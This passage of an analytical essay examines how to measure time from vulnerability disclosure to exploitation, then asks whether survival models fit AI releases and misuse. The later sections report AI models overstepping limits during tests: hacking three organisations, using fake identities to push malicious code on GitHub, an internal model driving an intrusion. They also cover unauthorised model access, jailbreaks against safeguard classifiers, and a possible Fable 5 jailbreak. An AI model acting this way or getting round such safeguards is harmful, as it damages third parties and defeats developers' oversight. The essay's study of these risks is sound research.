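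A median that counts only flaws attacked within 90 days can also miss a real change. If the wait before attack is exponentially distributed with an average of 12 months, that median is about 42 days. If attackers became twice as fast, cutting the average to 6 months, the median would fall only to about 40 days. The share of eventually attacked flaws that attackers reached within 90 days would rise clearly, from 22 to 39 percent. The flat medians from Lbath and colleagues are therefore good evidence against a collapse in the first days after disclosure, but weaker evidence about longer waits.

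Even with the full denominator, the share of flaws attacked within a fixed window can't show whether attackers are exploiting flaws sooner or exploiting more of them. If the share attacked within six months doubled from 2 to 4 percent, attackers might be using twice as many flaws at the old pace, or they might be using the same flaws with the mean wait down from 12 months to 3.9. Longer follow-up is needed to distinguish the two. The share also falls when many new flaws are found that interest no attacker, even if the dangerous ones are no safer. This matters now because the number of published CVEs is growing quickly. Lbath and colleagues count 89,749 between January and October, up from 39,638 in the same months a year earlier.

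VulnCheck's more familiar figures group flaws by when their exploitation became known. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found evidence of exploitation on or before the CVE's publication day for 28.96 percent of the 884 flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025, up from 23.6 percent in 2024. Garrity later gave 28.93 percent for 2025 and 23.43 percent for the first half of 2026, so the rise had reversed. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which looks like acceleration.

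But the growth in disclosures could produce such a fall by itself. The code in VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* selects every flaw added to the catalogue in a given year, however old the flaw is, so the average wait depends on how many young flaws there are to attack. If waits are again exponential with a mean of 12 months, and the number of disclosures is the same every year, the waits that end in any given year average 12 months. If disclosures double every year, recent flaws outnumber old ones and the average falls to 7.1 months, though each flaw faces the same hazard as before. With CVE publications rising this quickly, a drop from 120 days to 80 is hard to interpret as attackers getting faster.

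### Listing dates are not attack dates

All these calculations treat the recorded date as the date of the attack, or close to it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident centre, CIRCL, checked what the dates in their own system represented. Of 3,756 exploitation dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalogue listed a large batch of flaws or the system imported one. On 14 October 2023, for example, a single import of old honeypot records added 324 flaws. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the attacks on these flaws began earlier, often years earlier.

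Batch entries affect the recorded wait far more for old flaws than for new ones. A flaw from 2018 that CISA added in bulk on the day its catalogue opened has a recorded wait of about three to four years, while a flaw from 2023 could be added within a day. The recorded wait would therefore shorten from one cohort to the next even if attackers got no faster. This can't by itself explain the Clock's early medians, because CISA supplies few of the Clock's dates and the 771-day median predates CISA's list. But any source that recorded attacks on older flaws only in retrospect has the same problem.

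Some recorded dates are too early. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one catalogue, Previdian, had filled in 375 of its 3,302 listing dates with the CVE's publication time, copied to the second. Treating these as real dates more than doubled the number of apparent zero-days (flaws exploited before disclosure), from 69 to 157.

Listing dates also weaken the evidence against a collapse. The 2 to 5 days that Lbath and colleagues report include the time CISA needs to confirm an attack and list the flaw. If attackers had become three days faster while CISA became three days slower, the median would not have changed.

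### Negative waits

Jericho, a researcher who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, makes the sharpest criticism of the Clock in a blog post titled *Zero Day Clock*. Jericho objects that the site defined its measure in two ways, one ending with an attack and the other with the availability of an exploit. The complaint was fair, but the June 2026 version of the site consistently refers to confirmed exploitation. The site still uses exploit-code dates for some older flaws, so the event that ends the measured time is not quite the same across the series.

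Jericho also argues that hardly anyone was tracking exploitation systematically in 2018, so the series compares thin early records with much fuller recent ones. The post says CISA's catalogue launched in October 2022. It launched in November 2021, but the argument still holds for 2018. The argument also applies to some extent to the fall from 68 days in 2022 to zero in 2025, because VulnCheck, which supplies most of the Clock's dates, opened its catalogue only in early 2024 and could record earlier attacks only in retrospect. Truncation also shortens the recent waits.

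Another objection is that a CVE's publication date is often later than the first public notice of the flaw, so attacks between the two dates appear to have come before disclosure. VulnCheck's own researcher, Garrity, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that some flaws appeared in public advisories, were then exploited, and received a published CVE only afterwards. Jericho counts 89 zero-days for 2024 in VulnDB, while the Clock had 320. Some of this gap comes from definitions, since the Clock includes flaws exploited on the day they were published. Jericho suspects that most of the apparent trend is an error in the data but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the Clock's raw data.

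Gerlach (2026) defends the series in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, a post on the security company StackHawk's website. By August 2026, the Clock's trimmed mean for that year, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent of times, had reached minus 23 hours. Gerlach accepts that recent flaws have not been followed for long enough, but argues that this can only pull an average towards zero and cannot make it negative.

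Truncation never gives a negative time to a flaw that attackers reached after disclosure, but it can make an average negative by removing the long positive waits that would have balanced the negative ones. Suppose attackers first use 20 out of every 100 exploited flaws 30 days before disclosure, and the other 80 after an exponential wait with a mean of 12 months. The true average is about 286 days after disclosure. One month after disclosure, attackers have used all of the first 20 but only about 6 of the other 80. The average among flaws attacked so far is minus 19 days, and zero-days appear to make up 76 percent of the total, when the true share is 20 percent. Trimming the extremes would leave the average negative.

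Gerlach also predicts that the sign for 2026 will not change as more data arrive, but it had already changed once. The table in Zero Day Clock's guide, which the May audit checked, gives a mean of plus 2.4 days for 2026, based on only 44 flaws.

The defence is right that truncation cannot affect the number of flaws that attackers had used by publication day, because every cohort has already passed that day. Multiplying the Clock's sample sizes by its percentages gives about 50 such flaws for 2018, 150 for 2021, 300 for 2024 and 260 for 2025. Even if many of these are mislabelled, the rise to 2024 needs an explanation other than short follow-up. Attackers may be using more zero-days, as Mandiant's figures suggest. Better and faster recording could also explain much of the rise, as could changes in which flaws receive a CVE. Garrity links the jump in exploited flaws since 2024 to databases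 of WordPress plugin flaws that began assigning CVEs on a large scale.

AI is a poor explanation for most of the reported fall. Lbath and colleagues note that Mandiant's mean had already dropped to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. By 2026 AI could do much more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote working browser exploits from public patches within hours. Yet the median time from a CVE record to public exploit code was 5 days in 2026, up from 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be absorbing the extra flaws, or that attackers are not yet using these systems at scale or in ways the catalogues capture. We cannot yet tell from the public records which is right.

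## Which features of a flaw predict fast exploitation?

Waiting times vary widely between flaws, which an average doesn't show. Security teams can't fix every flaw at once, so researchers have worked a lot on predicting which ones attackers will exploit. Much less of their work predicts when. A feature can affect whether attackers exploit a flaw without affecting how soon they do, and vice versa.

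If p is the share of flaws that attackers will ever use, and S₁(t) is the survival function for those flaws alone, the survival function for all flaws is:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₁(t)

The never-event share, 1 − p, is the fraction of flaws that attackers never use. Suppose attackers eventually use 10 percent of browser flaws, after an exponential wait with a mean of 12 months, and 5 percent of router flaws, after an exponential wait with a mean of 3 months. One month after disclosure, they will have used 0.8 percent of the browser flaws and 1.4 percent of the router flaws. After a year, they will have used 6.3 percent and 4.9 percent. Router flaws are more urgent, although browser flaws are more likely to be attacked eventually. A Cox model with one constant hazard ratio would combine the differences in speed and eventual share into a single number.

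### EPSS and its 30-day window

The best-known predictor is EPSS, which is published free by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, the system collects information about each flaw and daily evidence of exploitation, then trains a model to relate the two. Every day it updates the information and recalculates the probability that each published CVE will be exploited in the next 30 days. According to *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to rank flaws for weekly review, the inputs to version 3 included severity, the availability of exploit code and the activity of security advisories.

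EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Forecasters also need accurate probabilities, which a good ranking does not guarantee. The company refined the probabilities in version 5 too. Outsiders have limited ways to check the system. The coordination centre CERT/CC called the development process opaque, even to members of the interest group that FIRST runs for EPSS.

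A 30-day probability doesn't show how the remaining risk is spread over later months. EPSS also predicts any observed exploitation, not just the first attack. Jacobs (2025) reported in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* that around 12,000 flaws show evidence of exploitation every month. VulnCheck counted 884 flaws newly known to be exploited in all of 2025. These counts come from different sources, but most of the exploitation EPSS predicts must involve flaws that attackers have used before.

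A series of 30-day probabilities can still approximate a waiting-time model. Let q₁ be the chance of a first attack in the first 30 days, q₂ the chance in the next 30 days for a flaw not yet attacked, and so on. The chance of getting through m periods without an attack is then:

S(30m) = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₘ)

Each q is a discrete-time hazard. To estimate these hazards, an analyst gives each flaw one row of data per 30-day period, through the first attack or the end of observation, and fits a logistic regression to all the rows. Unattacked flaws contribute rows until observation ends, which accounts for right censoring.

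EPSS scores are a rough substitute for these hazards, and an analyst can't know the later scores at the start. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025. Its score was 0.035 on day 7 and 0.638 on day 30. An analyst who assumed on day 7 that the probability would stay at 3.5 percent per 30-day period would have estimated a 90-day risk of about 10 percent. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on day 82.

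### Exploit code and the patch

Public exploit code is one of the strongest predictors of whether attackers will use a flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* covers nearly 60,000 CVEs published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of them, sensors had detected attacks on 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent had both. Sensors had detected attacks on 20 percent of the flaws with public code and 2.6 percent of those without it, but about two thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code.

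Among attacked flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity, spread across six times as many organisations. But these comparisons don't show whether the code or the attacks came first. Code makes attacks easier, and people are also more likely to write code for a flaw that attackers already find attractive.

In the report's best-known result, exploitation came an average of 98 days earlier (median 90) when exploit code came out before the patch than when the patch came first. These figures describe the whole build-up of exploitation activity rather than the first attack. The gap between the two cases also widens over time, so longer follow-up gives a larger average. The previous volume in the series found a shift of 47 days.

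Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that publishing exploit code before a patch neither helped defenders nor made attacks visible sooner. Organisations took a mean of 63 days to fix flaws whose code came before the patch, compared with 53 days for other flaws. The signatures that security products use to recognise an attack also tended to arrive later when the code came first. Kenna and Cyentia concluded that publishing code before a patch helps attackers.

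That conclusion is plausible, but some of the 98 days may come from the choice of time zero. The report's figures count days from the patch, and in the code-first group attackers already had the code by then. Suppose attacks always begin 100 days after the code appears. If the code comes out 50 days before the patch, attacks begin 50 days after the patch. If it comes out 30 days after the patch, they begin 130 days after the patch. The difference is 80 days, although attackers took equally long in both cases. Defenders would still be worse off when the code comes first, since they can't install a patch that doesn't exist, but the result would not show that early code makes attackers work faster.

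Much public code also needs a lot more work before it can be used in an attack. Developers often receive a proof of concept, a short program that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the software. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021) found in *Expected Exploitability* that the existence of such a program is a poor predictor of whether anyone will build a functional exploit, which achieves the full effect the flaw allows. The program's complexity is a better predictor, because every functional exploit also has to trigger the flaw.

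Suciu and colleagues built a score called expected exploitability, which estimates the probability of a functional exploit and changes as new evidence appears. They trained it on 103,137 flaws, using technical write-ups, social media posts and features of the code. One month after disclosure, 86 percent of the flaws it flagged had functional exploits, compared with 49 percent for existing metrics. The score needed about ten days of evidence to approach its best performance, but half of the exploits that Householder and colleagues timed were public within two days.

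Some of the flaws that Suciu and colleagues labelled as having no exploit would get one after their data ended. They treated such labels as errors, or label noise, and developed a training method that lost little accuracy even when evidence was missing for 20 percent of exploits. A survival model would instead treat these flaws as right-censored. The score predicts whether exploits will be developed, not whether they will be used in attacks, which also depends on what attackers want and how well targets defend themselves.

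### Severity and popularity

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Kenna Security and Cyentia found that exploitation followed a similar timeline regardless of CVSS score. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's comparison, severity did worse than EPSS for flaws published between March and December 2025, but the result was unclear for early 2026.

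The first test compared EPSS and CVSS as ways for a hypothetical team to choose which 5 percent of flaws to examine, 30 days after publication. CISA listed 40 of the 38,368 flaws from 2025 as exploited in the following 180 days. The 1,919 flaws chosen using EPSS included 16 of the 40, and those chosen using CVSS included 5. A random choice would have included about 2. More flaws were tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 than the list had room for, but even the best possible tie-break would have raised the CVSS result to only 9. For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS list included 4 of 11 exploited flaws and the EPSS list 3, though a different tie-break could have reversed the order. Both tests used version 4 of EPSS.

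This comparison leaves out the fastest cases. By day 30, CISA had listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group, more than twice the number it listed in the next 180 days. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed those 92 because a team would already know about them, so the test measures how well each method picks out the slower attacks.

The parts of the severity score are more informative than the total. *Examining Exploitability Risk of Vulnerabilities* (Roumani and Nwankpa, 2020) fits a Cox model to 53,752 flaws, of which 9,198 had published exploits. *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (Ransbotham, 2008), a doctoral thesis, fits one to 1,252 flaws, of which attackers had used 153. The thesis uses alerts from intrusion detection systems at client sites of the security firm SecureWorks in 2006 and 2007. These systems compare network traffic with the signatures of known attacks. In the table,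 "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

| Feature of the flaw | Hazard ratio for published exploit code (Roumani and Nwankpa) | Hazard ratio for a detected attack (Ransbotham) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs to log in | 0.52 | not in the model |
| Attack is complex | 0.78 | 1.46 (medium, n.s.), 1.50 (high) |
| Exposes confidential data | 2.10 | 1.32 (n.s.) |
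| Lets attacker alter data | 2.34 | 2.10 |
| Disrupts the service | 1.19 | 0.89 (n.s.) |
| Patch available at disclosure | not in the model | 0.48 |
| Detection signature available at disclosure | not in the model | 2.38 |

The models all indicate that attackers favour flaws that let them alter data, but their results on complexity conflict. The thesis's own results on complexity also conflict. In its separate regression on whether an attack occurred at all, flaws of medium complexity had only 0.39 times the odds of simple ones. Roumani and Nwankpa excluded 3,257 flaws whose exploits predated publication, so their ratios describe only later exploits.

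The apparent effect of signatures may come partly from how attacks are detected. An intrusion detection system cannot recognise an attack until it has a signature for it, so a flaw with an early signature can also enter the attack records early. Kenna Security and Cyentia found that 17 percent of attacked flaws showed exploitation on the day the signature arrived, which suggests that some of those attacks had started earlier. Ransbotham suggests another explanation, that attackers learn how to exploit a flaw by studying the signature.

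The popularity of a product has a similar problem. Larger firms had a hazard ratio of 1.26 in Roumani and Nwankpa's model, but the model measured size by total assets, which are only a loose guide to how many people use the flawed product. Kenna Security and Cyentia found that Adobe's products had the largest share of flaws under attack. The speed of exploitation varied much less between suppliers than the speed at which customers installed patches. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws, and about 900 days to fix half of their Linux and SAP flaws.

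Attacks on popular products are also easier to see. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02 percent of organisations. A service monitoring 1,000 randomly chosen organisations would have at most an 18 percent chance of seeing such a flaw attacked. A flaw in widely used software could therefore have a shorter recorded time to exploitation than one in rarely used software, even if attackers first exploited both at the same time.

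### How the flaw was disclosed

Ransbotham's thesis mainly examined whether vulnerability markets help. These markets are companies that pay researchers for reporting flaws, and the thesis covered two, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative. The payments encourage people to report flaws instead of selling them to criminals, but the companies could leak the flaws they buy, deliberately or through the signatures they give to customers.

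After adjusting for the technical features of the flaws, Ransbotham found that flaws disclosed through a market had a hazard ratio of 0.27 in the first week, 0.45 over the first month and 0.73 over the whole period. The first two estimates were significant only at the 10 percent level, and the third was not statistically significant. The first-week estimate was based on just 39 attacks. Market disclosure was also associated with about 28 percent fewer alerts per day.

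The rise in the ratio suggests that the proportional hazards assumption fails. There were 74 attacks in the first month and 79 afterwards. If the overall log hazard ratio is treated as an average of the two periods, weighted by the number of attacks, the ratio after the first month is about 1.1, which means practically no protection. Market disclosure seems to have given defenders more time without much effect on which flaws attackers eventually used.

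Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, also found that markets lengthened the time to exploitation but did not reduce its likelihood. Their 2012 journal article of the same title is more favourable and concludes that market disclosure also reduces the risk of exploitation. The evidence for delay is therefore more consistent than the evidence for prevention. The benefit may not come from the payments, since the thesis suggests that attackers could be slowed by restricting who gets the information.

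### When high scores go with slow attacks

Mayoral-Vilches studied exploited flaws in the EU's vulnerability database, nearly all of which also appear in CISA's catalogue. Among those published after 2021, flaws with higher EPSS scores tended to take slightly longer to be listed as exploited after publication (rank correlation 0.15). Of the flaws listed within a day, 42 percent had an EPSS score below 10 percent. Mayoral-Vilches concluded that EPSS was failing as a guide to what to fix first.

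The sample contains only exploited flaws, which is enough to make a useful score look useless. Here is an invented population of 10,000 flaws:

| | Score of 10% or more | Score below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 500 | 9,500 |
| Attacked within a day | 29 | 21 |
| Attacked later | 71 | 19 |
| Share of attacked flaws reached within a day | 29% | 53% |
| Share of all flaws reached within a day | 5.8% | 0.22% |

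Low-scoring flaws account for 42 percent of the fastest attacks, as in the real data, and those that are attacked have shorter waits than attacked high-scoring flaws. Yet a high-scoring flaw is 26 times as likely as a low-scoring one to be attacked within a day. This doesn't show in the exploited sample because it leaves out the 9,460 low-scoring flaws that nobody attacked. The low-scoring flaws that remain are unusual, and many could be zero-days that a few skilled attackers were already using. CISA would list such flaws quickly, but they might never cause the widespread activity that EPSS predicts.

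Another problem is that Mayoral-Vilches read all the scores on 1 July 2026, after the flaws had been listed. He argues that this should make EPSS look more predictive than it is, because scores rise once exploitation is known. But the age of the flaws could produce the opposite bias. A flaw published in 2022 and listed in 2025 has a long wait and has had years to accumulate exploit code and attack reports, while one published in June 2026 can have only a short wait and little such evidence. Analyzing old and new flaws together would therefore link high scores to long waits.

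### Features that change over time

Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues avoided the problem of late scores by using the last weekly snapshot before each flaw entered CISA's catalogue. They compared flaws listed within 30 days of the first weekly review that could have included them with flaws listed later. The later group still had higher EPSS scores, while the early group had more recent exploit evidence. The number of GitHub security advisories did not differ significantly between the groups.

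These differences are hard to interpret because the snapshots capture the flaws at different ages. A flaw listed three weeks after publication will rarely have exploit code more than three weeks old and has had little time to build a high EPSS score, while a flaw listed late may have had years. The analyst has to compare flaws of the same age to learn whether the score predicts speed.

EPSS scores and exploit code are time-varying covariates, meaning features whose values can change while the flaw is waiting to be attacked. The Cox model can handle them if X becomes a function of time:

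h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × X(t))

At each attack, the model compares the attacked flaw with every other flaw that had reached the same age without an attack, using each flaw's feature values at that age. If exploit code for a flaw appears on day 40, the model treats the flaw as having no code for the first 39 days and having code from then on.

Sorting flaws by whether they ever had exploit code before an attack gives badly wrong answers. Suppose code has no effect on attacks, and every flaw has a hazard of 0.1 per month of being attacked and the same hazard of getting code. Half the flaws are attacked before any code appears, after an average of 5 months. The other half get code after an average of 5 months and are attacked an average of 10 months later. Flaws with code thus take 15 months on average to be attacked, three times as long as the others, because a flaw has to go unattacked for some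 time to get code first.

The opposite mistake is to use evidence from after the forecast date. CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 0.035 on day 7 and 0.638 on day 30, so testing a day-7 forecast with the later score would credit EPSS with a warning that nobody had yet. Roumani and Nwankpa controlled for the year of the exploit, which may be reasonable for explaining past cases. A forecaster can't do this because the year is part of what they are trying to predict. Even severity scores can change. CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 on day 7, but by day 30 the US National Vulnerability Database had rated it 8.8.

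Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues therefore gave each snapshot a cutoff date and used only evidence available by then. The cutoff matters because EPSS scores changed in 61 percent of pairs of consecutive snapshots of the same flaw. They also removed exact dates and CVE identifiers, which could let a model recognise a flaw it had seen before. They kept flaws from the training data out of the test. They could not reconstruct every past version of the US database, so they dropped the fields most likely to contain later information.

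Under these rules, their best model's weekly top 20 included 80 percent of the flaws that CISA would list within 30 days, more than three times the share in EPSS's top 20. But the typical weekly pool held only about 510 flaws, because the researchers sampled 50 unlisted flaws for every one about to be listed. Finding the same flaws among all the unlisted CVEs would be much harder.

Cutoff dates make a test fair, but a long forecast also depends on which tools appear later, and the forecaster doesn't know that on the day a flaw is disclosed or an AI is released. One solution is to model the arrival of tools as well. Suppose a flaw's hazard of attack is 0.02 per month without exploit code and 0.2 with it, and code appears at a rate of 0.05 per month. The chance of an attack within six months is about 21 percent. Assuming code will never appear gives 11 percent, and assuming it is available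 from the first day gives 70 percent.

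## Does an AI release behave like a disclosed flaw?

An AI release behaves like a disclosed flaw in some respects. Both give many people a new way to cause harm, usually on a date that anyone can look up, and the harm follows once somebody works out how to use it. These similarities are enough for survival models to apply. But nothing permanently ends the danger from a model the way a patch can for a flaw. A model also has many harmful uses, so an analyst has to decide which of them to forecast.

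In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the weights (the trained parameters) of its larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake text. The company called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", after the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that the AI debate had adopted conclusions from software security as well as its vocabulary. They thought openness probably helped security less in AI than in software.

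### The steps side by side

Releasing a model corresponds to disclosing a flaw. Attackers can exploit a flaw before it is disclosed, but outsiders normally can't use a new model until its developer gives them access, so misuse before release should be rare and would require a leak or a theft. Attackers also learn from a disclosure what to exploit, but with a model they have to find out which harmful uses work. Some are obvious, as generating fake text was for GPT-2.

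Ready-made tools correspond to exploit code. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that unskilled attackers struggle to apply research published without code or tools, but publication often prompts others to build them. Something similar has happened in hacking, where by September 2026 Anthropic was finding the automated methods of the 2025 espionage campaign among every class of attacker it investigated. Public frameworks such as PentAGI now supply much of the software needed to have a model carry out an attack step by step. The match is close, but the timing can differ because a framework built around an older model may work with a new one on the day of release, whereas exploit code can't be written until someone finds the flaw.

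Misuse of an AI release corresponds to an attack on a disclosed flaw, but it can be harder to recognise. While investigating biological misuse, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served both good and harmful purposes. The company concluded that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields. An analyst deciding whether misuse has occurred faces the same difficulty.

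AI releases differ most from disclosed software flaws in how they can be fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe note that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates spread it easily. The nearest equivalents for AI are safeguards and account bans. Claude Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. Anthropic still thought preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch in time.

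Banning a user leaves the capability in place. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. The developer of a hosted model can, however, change a safeguard for every user at once, whereas fixes to most software don't take effect until users install them. Open-weight models lack this advantage, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

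A model also has safeguards from the day it is released, whereas users install a software patch only after the flaw is disclosed. People then look for ways around the model's safeguards, so the hazard for a well-guarded model could start low and jump when a jailbreak spreads. An analyst therefore shouldn't simply reuse the falling hazard curve from software flaws.

### When the clock starts

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for each model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the release of its weights, and its deployment by the kind of user being studied. The gap between announcement and weight release varies widely. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest weights 264 days after announcing the model. The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on the same day in July 2026, then published the weights 11 days later. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1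 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were all announced and released as weights on the same day. Even published weights may be impractical to run, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3.

The start date should depend on the type of misuse. For theft or abuse by insiders, it should be when the first partners get access. For misuse by ordinary customers, it should be when the public gets access, and for misuse that depends on removing safeguards, when the weights become available. An announcement alone can matter if it shows rivals or criminals that a capability is possible.

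For a technique, such as a new way to produce fake video, the natural starting point is publication, but researchers may publish the basic result, the code, the trained network and an easy-to-use tool at different times. Outsiders can also release a capability before its developer does. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version before OpenAI released the original, to show that withholding it was futile.

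Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of release date can matter. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 for use by organisations that secure important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), but many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic started with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 organisations on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The first public model of the same class, Fable 5, followed on 9 June.

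Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of other people, in a private online forum, had gained access much earlier, on the day of the announcement. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), they had used the model regularly since then, but not for cybersecurity.

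| Time zero | Wait until first known unauthorised access | Wait until first known malicious cyber use |
|---|---|---|
| Partners start using Mythos Preview, several weeks before 7 April | several weeks | more than 146 days |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview, 7 April | 0 days | more than 146 days |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | −63 days | more than 83 days |
| Release of weights | clock not started | clock not started |

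The last column is right-censored at the end of August 2026, when the period covered by Anthropic's September misuse report ends. The public had access for 64 of the 83 days because of a 19-day suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June to comply with an export-control order. It restored access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

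The figure of minus 63 days treats Mythos Preview and Fable 5 as one release, which is debatable. The public did not get the full hacking ability of the Mythos class in June, because Fable passes risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic still limits the newer Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). The public-access clock for the unrestricted capability has arguably not started, unless somebody finds a good enough jailbreak.

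An analyst who chose time zero and the event after seeing these results could report either a same-day event or no event in 146 days. It is safer to record all the dates and choose time zero and the event in advance.

### What counts as the event

Someone who asks a model to write a computer virus has attempted misuse, even if the model refuses. If the model complies, the misuse has succeeded even if the virus never infects anything, but harm requires a victim. The new model provides a material gain over older tools only if the person could not have done as much, or done it as fast or as cheaply, without it. An event counts as the first documented misuse only if the model complied, because a person whose request was refused hasn't used the capability.

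The dispute over Fable 5 shows how far apart these events can be. The government acted three days after launch, and Anthropic understood the reason to be a possible jailbreak. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On this reading, in which Anthropic had an obvious interest, someone got around a safeguard almost immediately but caused no known harm and gained nothing over existing tools.

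Measuring gain also requires a baseline, and Anthropic has used two. Its launch announcement for Fable described uplift as help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as search engines. Its September report assessed how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, judging by speed, scale and depth. If an older model would have served equally well, a new model could provide a lot of uplift by the second measure and none by the first. For a decision about a new release, the better baseline is the tools that will be available anyway.

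The first misuse of any kind may come within hours of release and reveal very little. Suppose 10 million people use a model, and one in a million misuses it each day. That makes ten misuses a day, so the first comes after 2.4 hours on average. A safeguard that prevented nine out of ten would lengthen the average wait only to a day.

Now suppose a particular, much rarer misuse happens once every 10 billion user-days. With the same number of users, its hazard is 0.001 per day, and the chance of seeing it within a year is 31 percent. The same safeguard would cut that chance to 3.6 percent. A developer could act on that difference, so the first misuse of a specified kind is worth forecasting.

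*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) requires an analyst to name the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe before counting incidents. The framework is designed for counts, but it is easy to adapt to waiting times. For example, an analyst could ask how long after a hosted model opens to the public a person first uses it to steal data from a company's network, if this happens within two years. If many incidents match only part of the description, the question may be too narrow, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest revising it.

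Their example also shows why the definition must say whether safety tests count. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and three of the 12 full matches for 2025 were reports of safety tests.

Some tests in 2026 affected real systems. *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) covers one set of cases. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes another case, in which Anthropic's model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents are serious, but they are not misuse, because no person intended the harm.

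Including them would change the results. Mythos 5 launched on 9 June, so the wait until the July incident would be between three and eight weeks. Some incidents have no release date to count from. For example, OpenAI investigated a July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face and identified an internal research model as the principal driver.

Excluding such an incident means that we keep measuring the time to misuse, since people can still misuse the model afterward. An attack that a person orders counts as misuse, even if the model carries out nearly all of it.

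### Objections to the analogy

A single waiting time makes little sense for a model, because a model serves thousands of purposes, whereas a flaw is one defect. Each pair of release and harm type needs its own waiting time. Anthropic's September report divides misuse into seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and illicit distillation. The report's one distillation case on a Fable or Mythos-class model almost certainly involved Fable, since the company saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. If so, Fable's waiting time for distillation ended within 83 days of launch, when no hacking case had yet been recorded for it.

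Ten releases and seven harm types give 70 clocks, but these carry less information than 70 independent clocks would, because one jailbreak can make several events happen sooner. The analysis therefore has to treat clocks from the same release as related.

Attackers may also use a rival model if they find it good enough, in which case the new model's measured time to misuse will be long even though the harm has happened. A second clock can cover this case by starting when any model first offers the capability and stopping when anyone misuses it through any model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* similarly defines an adequate substitute for a specified capability. One model may replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion.

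Counting by capability also helps when one operation uses several models. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of dating apps in which Claude played the fake personas, another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model generated profile pictures. If we counted by model instead, this one fraud operation could end the measured time from release to fraud for all three.

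Releases are also few and unlike one another. If every release had the same constant hazard, the precision of the estimate would depend mainly on the number of events, d. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from the estimated mean wait divided by f to the mean wait multiplied by f, where:

f = exp(1.96 / √d)

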